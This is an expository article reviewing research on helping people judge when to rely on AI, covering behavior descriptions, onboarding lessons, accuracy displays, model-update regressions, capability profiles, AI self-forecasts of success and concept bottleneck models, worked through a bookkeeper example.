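Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) write in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that AI failures can be hard to repair, because new training data can be expensive and fixing one problem in a neural network often causes others. They see telling users about a weakness as a stopgap while developers work on it.

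### How software finds and describes the patterns

Sometimes the groups are obvious, as with typed and handwritten invoices. When they aren't, software can search for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called IntegrAI that does this. It needs records of how well people do on their own and when they choose to use the AI. The method works in three stages.

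1. The software turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases near each other. It then searches for regions where people would do better by changing their habits, either by using the AI more or by ignoring it. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same advice should suit most of the cases in it.
2. A language model compares 15 examples from inside the region with 5 from outside and writes a description. The software then looks for cases that the description fits badly, either outside cases that resemble it or inside cases that don't, and the language model tries again.
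3. The user works through one lesson per region. She tries an example, finds out whether she and the AI were right, and then sees the description, the advice and more examples from the region. Afterwards she repeats any lessons she got wrong.

The outside examples in the second stage keep descriptions from becoming too broad. The method described a set of pictures that all contained apples as "fruit" without outside examples and as "apple" with them.

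This kind of training before the real work starts is called onboarding. IntegrAI's search takes the person's own ability into account, unlike Stringham and colleagues' two measures.

### What happened when researchers taught people

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) had earlier tested teaching from examples alone. Participants could answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or leave them to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty participants worked through nine teaching examples and, after each, wrote down a lesson about when to trust the AI. They then did 15 test questions without seeing the AI's answers. Another 50 had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

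The two groups scored about the same overall, 58.2 and 57.6 on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Only 25 of the 50 taught participants drew the right lessons, such as that the AI was good at a particular topic, which is discouraging because the pattern had no exceptions. Others wrote lessons that were too broad ("AI is good at people") or irrelevant. Those with the right lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest, but more attentive people may both learn and answer better, so the difference doesn't prove that the lessons helped.

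Cabrera and colleagues therefore told people the pattern directly. They showed "behavior descriptions", short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", next to the cases they applied to. The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Within each task, a third worked alone, a third saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and the descriptions. Each person judged 20 ordinary cases, on which the AI was 95% accurate, and ten cases from two groups on which it was 40% and 20% accurate.

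On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone, while people with just the AI did not. On birds, people with both also did better than the AI alone, which is complementary performance. On satellite images, neither the AI nor the descriptions made a significant difference, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help.

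However, overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers. The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the descriptions undid that harm.

The descriptions did not improve accuracy on the groups of hotel reviews where the AI did poorly, although participants could have improved it by reversing the AI's answers. If an AI is right only 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People in Li and Steyvers's experiment had similar trouble with an AI whose confidence was highest when it was wrong.

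In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI's lessons on two tasks. One was spotting traffic lights in blurred road images, where people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time. People using the AI were right 77.2% of the time without the lessons and 82.6% of the time with them, a significant improvement. When the software also displayed its advice beside each image, accuracy was only 79.9%, and people took longer.

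In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, and the lessons did not improve their accuracy. They were right 75.0% of the time without the lessons and 74.4% with them. The AI alone was right 72.9% of the time, and people alone 52.8%. All participants in both tasks had read an introductory card about the AI, which could include its accuracy on different kinds of case. The experiment therefore measured what the lessons added to that card, which may be less than the full value of telling people about an AI's weaknesses.

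### Why the lessons failed with a language model

Stringham and colleagues tried to find out what went wrong with GPT-3.5. They first ruled out a lack of patterns in its errors, since its error ratio was above 0.5 in seven subjects among the mathematics and health questions they examined.

They then checked whether software could find those patterns. A language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched the known weak subjects, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). IntegrAI scored 2.4 on mathematics and 2.7 on health. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.5 and 3.5. Bad descriptions could therefore explain why the lessons failed.

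Stringham and colleagues also suspected a problem with how the original experiment had measured success, because someone may learn when GPT-3.5 is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer. They therefore asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after learning its strengths and weaknesses. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 people were better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

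This second explanation seems stronger to me, because participants learned to make better predictions from the same descriptions that had failed to raise accuracy in 2023. But the experiment was small, most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, and everyone answered the same questions twice. Without an untaught group for comparison, we can't tell how much people would have improved just by seeing the questions again.

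The lessons also made people worse at anticipating failures on some subjects. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. A bookkeeper warned about "complicated invoices" would have the same problem, because she would have to guess which invoices count as complicated.

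Even when a lesson works, some users will know that they shouldn't trust the AI but won't be able to do the task without it. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help these users.

### Showing the AI's record on similar cases

Software can show, with each answer, how well the AI does on similar cases, so that people don't have to do the matching themselves. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other kinds of information. The 272 participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

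The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases. To group similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions, and people who end up at the same point form a group. For each case, participants could see the AI's accuracy for that person's group, for example 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%. The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the AI's mistakes, so the group figures were a rough guide.

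The five conditions and their average scores were:

| What participants saw | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after being told that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 80%. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more often but barely improved their scores. Even the last two groups gained only about one and a half correct decisions in 40. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gap.

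Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes in the experiment so that on four of them, the confidence or group accuracy shown was below 80%, which was a useful warning. On the other four it was above 80%, which made the wrong prediction look safer than usual.

People responded to both confidence scores and group accuracies. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, the odds of following a wrong prediction were 39% lower when the confidence score gave a warning and 45% lower when the group accuracy did. When the figures were falsely reassuring, those odds were 2.8 times as high with confidence scores and 1.9 times as high with group accuracies. For example, someone who would follow 70% of the wrong predictions without any figures would, with confidence scores, follow about 59% of those that came with a warning and 87% of those that came with false reassurance. With group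 accuracies, she would follow about 56% and 81%.

Over all eight mistakes, the good and bad effects largely cancelled out. Neither figure significantly changed how often people followed wrong predictions, so the recovery rate did not clearly rise. Scores improved mainly because both groups were more willing to accept right predictions, which raised the agreement rate.

Behzad and colleagues suggest that group accuracies helped people judge the AI slightly better than confidence scores did. But the two groups of participants didn't differ significantly on wrong predictions, and the confidence group had the higher average score. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI didn't differ significantly either.

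The bookkeeper faces the same risk with her two figures. From the 44% for handwritten invoices, she knows to be careful with the invoices that contain 140 of the 200 errors. That share, 70%, is the coverage of the patterns she has learned. The other 60 errors are in typed invoices, where the 92% may well make her less careful than if nobody had told her anything.

### When the AI changes

What the bookkeeper has learned about the AI can become wrong as soon as the vendor installs a new version. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on handwritten invoices from 44% to 84% but lowers it on typed ones from 92% to 88%. The AI's overall accuracy rises from 80% to 87%. But if she keeps reading the handwritten invoices herself, with 70% accuracy, their joint accuracy falls from 86.5% to 0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 70% = 83.5%.

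The old lesson is now bad advice, because handwritten invoices account for only 40 of the AI's 130 remaining errors per thousand and their error ratio has dropped to 0.19. She would do better to leave every invoice to the AI.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) illustrates the same problem with the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust an AI's advice on elderly patients. If an update introduces errors for those patients, she has no reason to look for them. The paper proposes adding a penalty during training that makes updates less likely to break what users rely on, though this may reduce accuracy.

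Negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, are common in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them across a range of updates and tasks, and found more of them when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. A small improvement in the overall score can therefore hide many changes in which cases the model gets right.

Users may not notice when a model update affects something they never thought to ask for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that a prompt stated or left out. Performance fell in 22.9% of the comparisons, and large falls were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write them than the May version.

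Users would benefit if software could flag the answers that an update has probably made worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available when the new model answers and found no universal predictor of these regressions.

Cabrera and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis for each new version and giving users updated descriptions. For the bookkeeper's firm, this would mean keeping a few hundred typed and handwritten invoices with known totals and testing every update on them before she uses it. She would then need to be told that handwriting is no longer the problem, or she will keep typing in totals that the AI now reads better than she does.

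## Predicting whether the AI will succeed at a task

The bookkeeper's accuracy figures cover work that the AI has done many times. They don't help much when she wants to hand over something new, such as finding out why the firm's books and its bank balance differ by 312 euros. An agent might spend an hour on that, so she would like to know beforehand whether it is likely to succeed. She could estimate this by comparing what the job demands with what tests have shown the AI can do, or by asking the AI.

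### Demand scales and ability profiles

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks and AI systems on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover features that make a task harder whatever its content. One is how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorised common questions. The other is how long a competent person would need, since ten simple sums are harder to get all right than one, even though they take no more mathematical ability.

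Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and its top level is "5 or above". The method has four steps:

1. A language model rates the demands of many test questions, using written descriptions of each level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings correlated strongly (0.86 on average) with the consensus of five people.
2. The AI system answers the questions. For each level of a scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and calculate the share that the system got right.
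3. They fit an S-shaped curve to these shares. The system's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Its 18 abilities make up its ability profile.
4. The language model rates a new task on the same scales, and the researchers compare its demands with the system's abilities.

The curve in the third step has roughly this form, where *d* is the demand level, θ the ability and *s* the steepness:

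P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*s*(*d* − θ)</sup>)

Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. With a steepness of 1, chosen here for illustration, it would get 91% of level 2 questions right, 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions. It would fail almost half of level 4 questions, so an ability of 4.3 doesn't mean that the system can be trusted with them.

Suppose the bookkeeper's AI has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 2.5 in applied knowledge, which includes business and law. If explaining the missing 312 euros requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 4 in applied knowledge, the AI will probably fail. The gap in applied knowledge is the likely reason, so she could give the AI the accounting rules it lacks instead of doing the whole job herself.

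Checking one scale at a time ignores how demands combine, so Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical model for each AI system to make their main predictions. They use the system's past results to train the model to estimate how likely the system is to answer a question correctly, given the question's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess.

### Why an ability should not depend on the mix of tasks

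A benchmark score depends on which questions the benchmark contains. A system with the illustrative curve above would score 79% on a test with 80% level 2 questions and 20% level 5 questions, but 45% if the proportions were reversed. Its curve and its ability of 4.3 would be the same in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with real results from Llama, which got 62% of the selected natural science questions right. Repeating the 699 level 5 questions 500 times would lower that score to below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

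This follows from the arithmetic, because the added questions are copies of old ones. A different set of level 5 questions might be harder in ways the scales don't capture, and then the estimated ability would change too. To test whether the scales capture enough, researchers have to predict results on unfamiliar questions.

### How well the profiles predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models, comparing their method with two others. One predicted success from numerical summaries of the words in each question, and the other was a language model trained to predict success from the full text of the questions. The table shows each method's AUC for telling a tested model's successes from its failures, averaged across models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

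| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Using a system's average score as the forecast for every question would give an AUC of 0.5, because the forecast never varies. Predictions based on demand levels have the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, which most closely match giving the AI an unfamiliar job. Their probabilities were also better calibrated on those benchmarks, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

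Even so, prediction got worse on new benchmarks, especially for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest system in the study, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the training questions, which included few very hard ones and left out many combinations of demands. This problem is worse for more capable systems, because they find nearly all the available questions easy. The questions were also text only, and few resembled an agent's work.

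Microsoft, which had several researchers on the project, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B in its summary of the work. That is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time. The 88% may be an AUC rather than an accuracy, since the 2025 paper gives AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar kinds of question.

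### Profiles for workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues apply the idea to office and manual work. They started with 18 capabilities of their own, such as planning and social understanding. They dropped two that their AI raters couldn't rate consistently and merged the rest into eight. They then used about 19,500 test questions to estimate the capabilities of six systems from Google and OpenAI.

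The study surveyed employees because rating the demands of every workplace task would have taken too long. In the 410 usable responses, employees picked the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most. A system's suitability score is the average of its capability levels, weighted by those points. For example, if an activity puts 70% of the weight on language and 30% on planning, a system at level 4 in language and level 2 in planning on the study's logarithmic scale scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

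This score can't show whether the system will succeed. Planning may be just as important for arranging one meeting as for a conference, so the system would get the same score for both, even though the conference takes much more planning. Prunty and colleagues say that their scores only compare systems, and that firms still need to run trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, and the order of the systems changed little between activities, largely because employees gave most activities similar weights. The bookkeeper's firm could use such a ranking to choose which AI to try, but she couldn't use it to decide which jobs to hand over. The study also didn't check the scores against results at work.

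### Asking the AI before it starts

Asking the AI is much easier, since it takes only one extra question. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They showed each model 1,140 short programming tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one, warning that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very serious mistake. Separately, they had it attempt the tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before making its forecast.

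Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. Discrimination, measured by AUC, is how well a model's forecasts separate tasks it would solve from tasks it wouldn't. All the models were overconfident, though most discriminated better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but there was no such trend for Llama or GPT.

In another experiment, models were offered nine programming contracts, one after another, and could accept or decline each. They earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. The experimenters chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Every model stayed overconfident, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned much more. They became more cautious, but not much better at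 telling which tasks they could solve. The models' decisions were largely rational given their own forecasts of success, so the losses came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

More recent models still overestimate their chances. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure a computer or repair software. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and by 22 and 38 points for two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on one task, which GLM-5.2 solved in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never solved.

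A small gap between a model's predicted and actual success rates may only mean that the model usually succeeds. If a model solves 90% of its tasks, its predicted success rate can be at most 10 percentage points too high, even if the prediction is 100% for every task.

### Forecasts during and after the work

An agent's forecast of whether it will succeed may improve as it learns more about the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the aim as a forecast at each step that matches the chance of completing the whole task, given everything that has happened so far. Judging each step separately wouldn't work, because there may be several good ways to continue.

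Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks that involved fixing real software. An agent could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and after each one it forecast again whether it would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUC rose at first because they quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, then fell below its starting value as their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than models without it. No programmers made forecasts for comparison, so we can't tell whether theirs would have been better.

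Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one agent work on 100 harder software tasks and another agent, using the same model, forecast the results. The forecasting agent could read the files but not run the code. It made forecasts before the work, during it and after reviewing the finished changes. In a variant of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

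The table shows how many percentage points the average forecast was too high, with the AUC in brackets:

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 (0.62) | 39 (0.58) | 26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 (0.53) | 55 (0.51) | 40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 (0.64) | 34 (0.55) | 20 (0.64) |

After an ordinary review, Gemini's average forecast was 77%, although only 22% of its attempts had succeeded. Its forecasts before the work were even worse, averaging 99%. For all three models, the AUC was slightly higher before the work than after an ordinary review. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUC could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing model overconfident.

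Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that the program would still leave the new information out of its output and gave the change a 25% chance. The change did fail. With Gemini and Claude, bug hunting lowered forecasts more for failed work than for successful work, though these differences too could be due to chance. With GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount, so the forecasts became less overconfident but no better at identifying failures. Because a bug hunt happens after the work is done, it can't help someone decide whether to give the AI the task, but it could help her decide whether to accept the result.

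Forecasts fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But it fell at least as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a user who stopped the agent whenever the forecast dropped would have stopped some tasks that were going to succeed. The Sonnet models in the earlier study became more confident over time, but they were judging their own work, while these forecasts came from a separate agent that read a record of the work.

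The pattern also depends on the type of task. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tested eight models on physical tasks, forecasts of how much would get done started close to complete success and moved towards the actual result as the work went on. But *AgentTime* (2026) found that giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 more evidence didn't consistently improve their forecasts of how long a programming task would take them.

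### Ranking tasks or giving probabilities

A forecast can put tasks in the right order and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose the bookkeeper has four jobs that she could hand to an agent:

| Job | True chance of success | Overconfident forecast | Uniform forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match payments to invoices | 90% | 99% | 55% |
| Find missing receipts | 70% | 95% | 55% |
| Correct the tax codes | 40% | 90% | 55% |
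| Explain the missing 312 euros | 20% | 85% | 55% |

The overconfident forecast ranks the jobs perfectly, but its probabilities are much too high. The uniform forecast is calibrated, but it can't rank the jobs because it gives them all the same probability.

If a success saves her 30 minutes and a failure loses her 60, handing over a job with a chance *p* of success saves time on average only if 30*p* > 60(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds. With the true chances, she would hand over the first two jobs and save an average of 24 minutes, but with the overconfident forecast, she would hand over all four and lose an average of 42. With the uniform forecast, she would keep them all and save nothing.

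To decide whether to delegate a job, she therefore needs correct probabilities that also differ between jobs. A ranking is enough only if she has already decided how many jobs to delegate. If she wanted to delegate exactly two, she could use the overconfident forecast to pick the right ones.

A good ranking is still useful because recalibrating it on past results can turn it into probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds that agents' confidence is useful for ranking, but not as a probability until it is recalibrated. If a forecast is the same for every job, recalibration can't make it show which jobs are more likely to succeed.

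For this reason, the low AUCs that Kaddour and colleagues found are more worrying than the overconfidence. Recalibrating GPT's ordinary reviews reduced their calibration error from 42 points to 1, compared with 30 for bug hunting. But with an AUC of 0.58, most of the corrected forecasts would be close to GPT's overall success rate of 35% and would do little to distinguish tasks it will complete from tasks it won't. The demand-based predictions had higher AUCs, but the comparison isn't fair because their questions ranged from very easy to very hard, which makes successes easier to predict than among software tasks that are all fairly difficult.

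### Forecasts and decisions to delegate

The main studies of both methods do not show whether forecasts improve people's decisions about what to delegate. Zhou, Barkan, Suvarna, Kaddour and their colleagues compared forecasts with what the AI achieved, but did not give the forecasts to people deciding what to delegate. Prunty and colleagues asked employees about their work, but did not test whether the suitability scores changed what they delegated.

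The closest evidence is about people's own expectations. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought the AI more likely to be right were more likely to delegate grammar, travel and image questions to it. A forecast that changes what people expect could therefore change what they delegate. However, participants changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. If people respond to forecasts in the same way, a bookkeeper whose estimate of the AI's chance of success should drop from 80% to 40% would lower it only to about 60%. She might then stop delegating jobs that need a two-thirds chance of success but continue delegating those that need only a 50% chance, although 40% is too low for both.

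## Intermediate results that lead to a decision

The bookkeeper may learn from a forecast how likely the AI is to get a job right, but not where a finished answer went wrong. Suppose the AI returns a total of 8,980 euros for an invoice with three lines, which the screen lists as 1,200, 480 and 7,300. She compares them with the paper invoice and sees that the third should be 1,300. She corrects it, and the software recalculates the total as 2,980.

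Spotting one misread digit let her remove an error of 6,000 euros. This works because the software computes the total only from the lines on the screen, and because addition is always reliable. Most AI advice lacks at least one of these properties.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built neural networks that work much like the invoice software. The first part of the network reads an input, such as a knee x-ray, and estimates a fixed list of concepts, which are features that people have names for, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space. The second part sees only those estimates and uses them to predict the answer, in this case how severe the arthritis is. With *x* for the input, *c* for the estimated concepts and *y* for the answer:

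*c* = *g*(*x*), then *y* = *f*(*c*)

The concepts are a bottleneck because the input can affect the answer only through them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept, and the model recomputes the severity. She can also change a concept to see whether the answer depends on it.

Training such a model requires examples labelled with both concepts and answers. Koh and colleagues used ten concepts for the x-rays and 112 for distinguishing 200 species of bird. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. Their best bottleneck model got 19.9% of the bird pictures wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. They simulated corrections by replacing the model's concept estimates with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from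 0 to 3. However, no radiologist made these corrections, and the simulation assumed that the person correcting the model never makes a mistake.

Even a true correction can make the answer worse, because the model learned *f* from data and *f* may be wrong. Koh and colleagues trained one version with both parts together and little weight on getting the concepts right. Entering the true concepts slightly increased its error, because the second part had learned to use values that didn't match the real concepts well. Training the second part on true concepts made corrections more effective, but the model was slightly less accurate when nobody corrected it.

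### Sub-results displayed beside the answer

The bookkeeper's screen could show the same three lines even if the total didn't depend on them. One part of the software might read the total printed at the bottom of the invoice while another reads the lines. If both misread the same kind of digit, she would see the same 8,980 and 7,300 as before, but correcting the line would leave the total unchanged.

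Koh and colleagues tested a network of this kind, which predicts the concepts and the answer side by side. It misclassified 16.2% of the birds, fewer than any of their bottleneck models, so a developer who cares only about accuracy may well prefer it.

In mixed designs, the answer depends both on the concepts and directly on the input. Correcting a concept then changes the answer, but perhaps not by enough. If the software averaged the sum of the lines and the printed total, correcting the third line would change the result from 8,980 to 5,980.

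Lines beside a total are still useful for checking it. If they add up to 2,980 and the total is shown as 8,980, at least one reading is wrong. But the bookkeeper could conclude from correct lines that the total is right only if the software added them up. To find out whether the total depends on a line, she can change the line and see whether the total changes. Even if it does, the total may also depend on something that the screen doesn't show.

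### Hidden information and missing concepts

In a bottleneck model, a concept can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Imagine an AI that flags suspicious invoices partly by the concept "new bank account", which it stores as a number from 0 to 1 and displays as "yes" if the number is above 0.5. In training, it may have learned to store a new account as 0.9 if the supplier is also new and 0.7 if the supplier is known, and to raise a flag only above 0.8. The bookkeeper sees "new bank account: yes" on two invoices and can't tell why only one is flagged. If she enters "yes" again on the unflagged invoice and the software records this as 1, a flag appears, although she has added no new information.

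Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a definition for leakage about the answer. It occurs if the stored value *Ĉ* of a concept reveals more about the answer *Y* than the true concept *C* does:

I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > I(*C*; *Y*)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute leakage to the usual training method, which rewards a model for storing each concept in its own place but doesn't stop it from storing other information there too. They add a penalty for the extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage in which a model is retrained with the concept labels shuffled among the images. The shuffled labels contain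 no information about the images, so a model that relied only on the concepts' meanings would have to guess. With ten categories, it would be right 10% of the time, and a higher score is a sign of leakage.

Removing all leakage makes a model less accurate if its list of concepts is incomplete, which Espinosa Zarlenga says is the normal case. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its concepts don't include scales. The invoice software has the same problem if a 100-euro discount appears in the footer and not in any line. Even if the bookkeeper corrects every line, the total will be 100 euros too high. A leaky model might get the total right by storing the first line as 1,100 while displaying 1,200, but the discount could disappear when she edits that line.

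Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes training models to stay accurate even when a person has set every concept, so that useful leakage survives corrections. This could keep the totals right, but the bookkeeper still wouldn't see the discount. An extra line for the discount would have solved both problems if the developer had known to include it.

### What people do when they can correct concepts

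*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that simulated corrections, which added a single concept to each image's description, produced gains of 12 to 14 percentage points on the categories that its model most often got wrong. But the concept came from the right category, so choosing it required knowing the answer.

Real users have gained much less. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with dermatology expertise diagnose skin images and 104 others, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack. Only 7 of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so. Their changes often made the concepts more accurate, but did not significantly improve their decisions. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, so the models seem to have weighed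 the concepts differently from the people. Just seeing the concepts did help the Blackjack players, although the groups were small.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a larger test with 705 people. Some judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as time pressure. Others told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten cases, of which the AI got eight right, and received no feedback. The table shows how often people were right:

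| What participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| The AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did better than people without AI and slightly better than the AI's 80%. But they didn't do significantly better overall on either task than people who saw only the answer. The clearest benefit was on emails that the AI got wrong, where people who saw concepts that they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Since there were only two possible answers, these figures are recovery rates.

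People left most of the AI's wrong concepts unchanged. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts on emails and 33% on sparrows, along with 9% and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest still changed only about a third of the wrong concepts on emails and half on sparrows.

On sparrows, people were right in 88% of the cases where they changed a concept and 79% of the cases where they didn't. People who changed a concept at least once averaged 86%, significantly better than those who saw only the answer. More motivated people may both change more concepts and judge more carefully. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because there was no such advantage on emails. But extra effort may improve accuracy more on sparrows, where a closer look can settle whether a chest is striped.

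They conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard for people and the concepts are easy to recognise. That is plausible, but the sparrow and email tasks differed in both respects, so the experiments can't show which one mattered.

Checking concepts also takes time. With a thousand invoices of six lines each, the bookkeeper would have to compare 6,000 amounts with the paper invoices. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore limits how many concepts a person may change per case when it tests corrections, and notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people check. In the simulations by Koh and colleagues, two corrections were enough on the x-rays, where the most useful concepts came first, but on the birds, where the order was random, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts.

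### Help with the steps before a decision

A concept bottleneck shows the steps that lead to the AI's answer, but an AI can also help with the steps a person takes before deciding. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied this for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill within hours, but the standard blood test takes at least eight.

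Researchers interviewed five physicians and a nurse whose hospital used an AI that calculated a sepsis risk score and raised an alarm if the score was high. All six ignored it. They complained that the alarm often came after they had started treatment, that it was usually false, and that the score came with no explanation or advice on what to do next. The researchers divide diagnosis into forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. The score addressed only the last step, where the clinicians felt it competed with their judgement. They would have preferred help with the earlier steps, such as choosing which laboratory tests to order.

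The researchers then built SepsisLab, a prototype that showed:

- the patient's past risk and a forecast for the next four hours, with a shaded band for the uncertainty;
- up to five missing laboratory tests, ranked by how much each would reduce that uncertainty;
- a preview of how the forecast and the band might change if the clinician ordered one or more of the tests.

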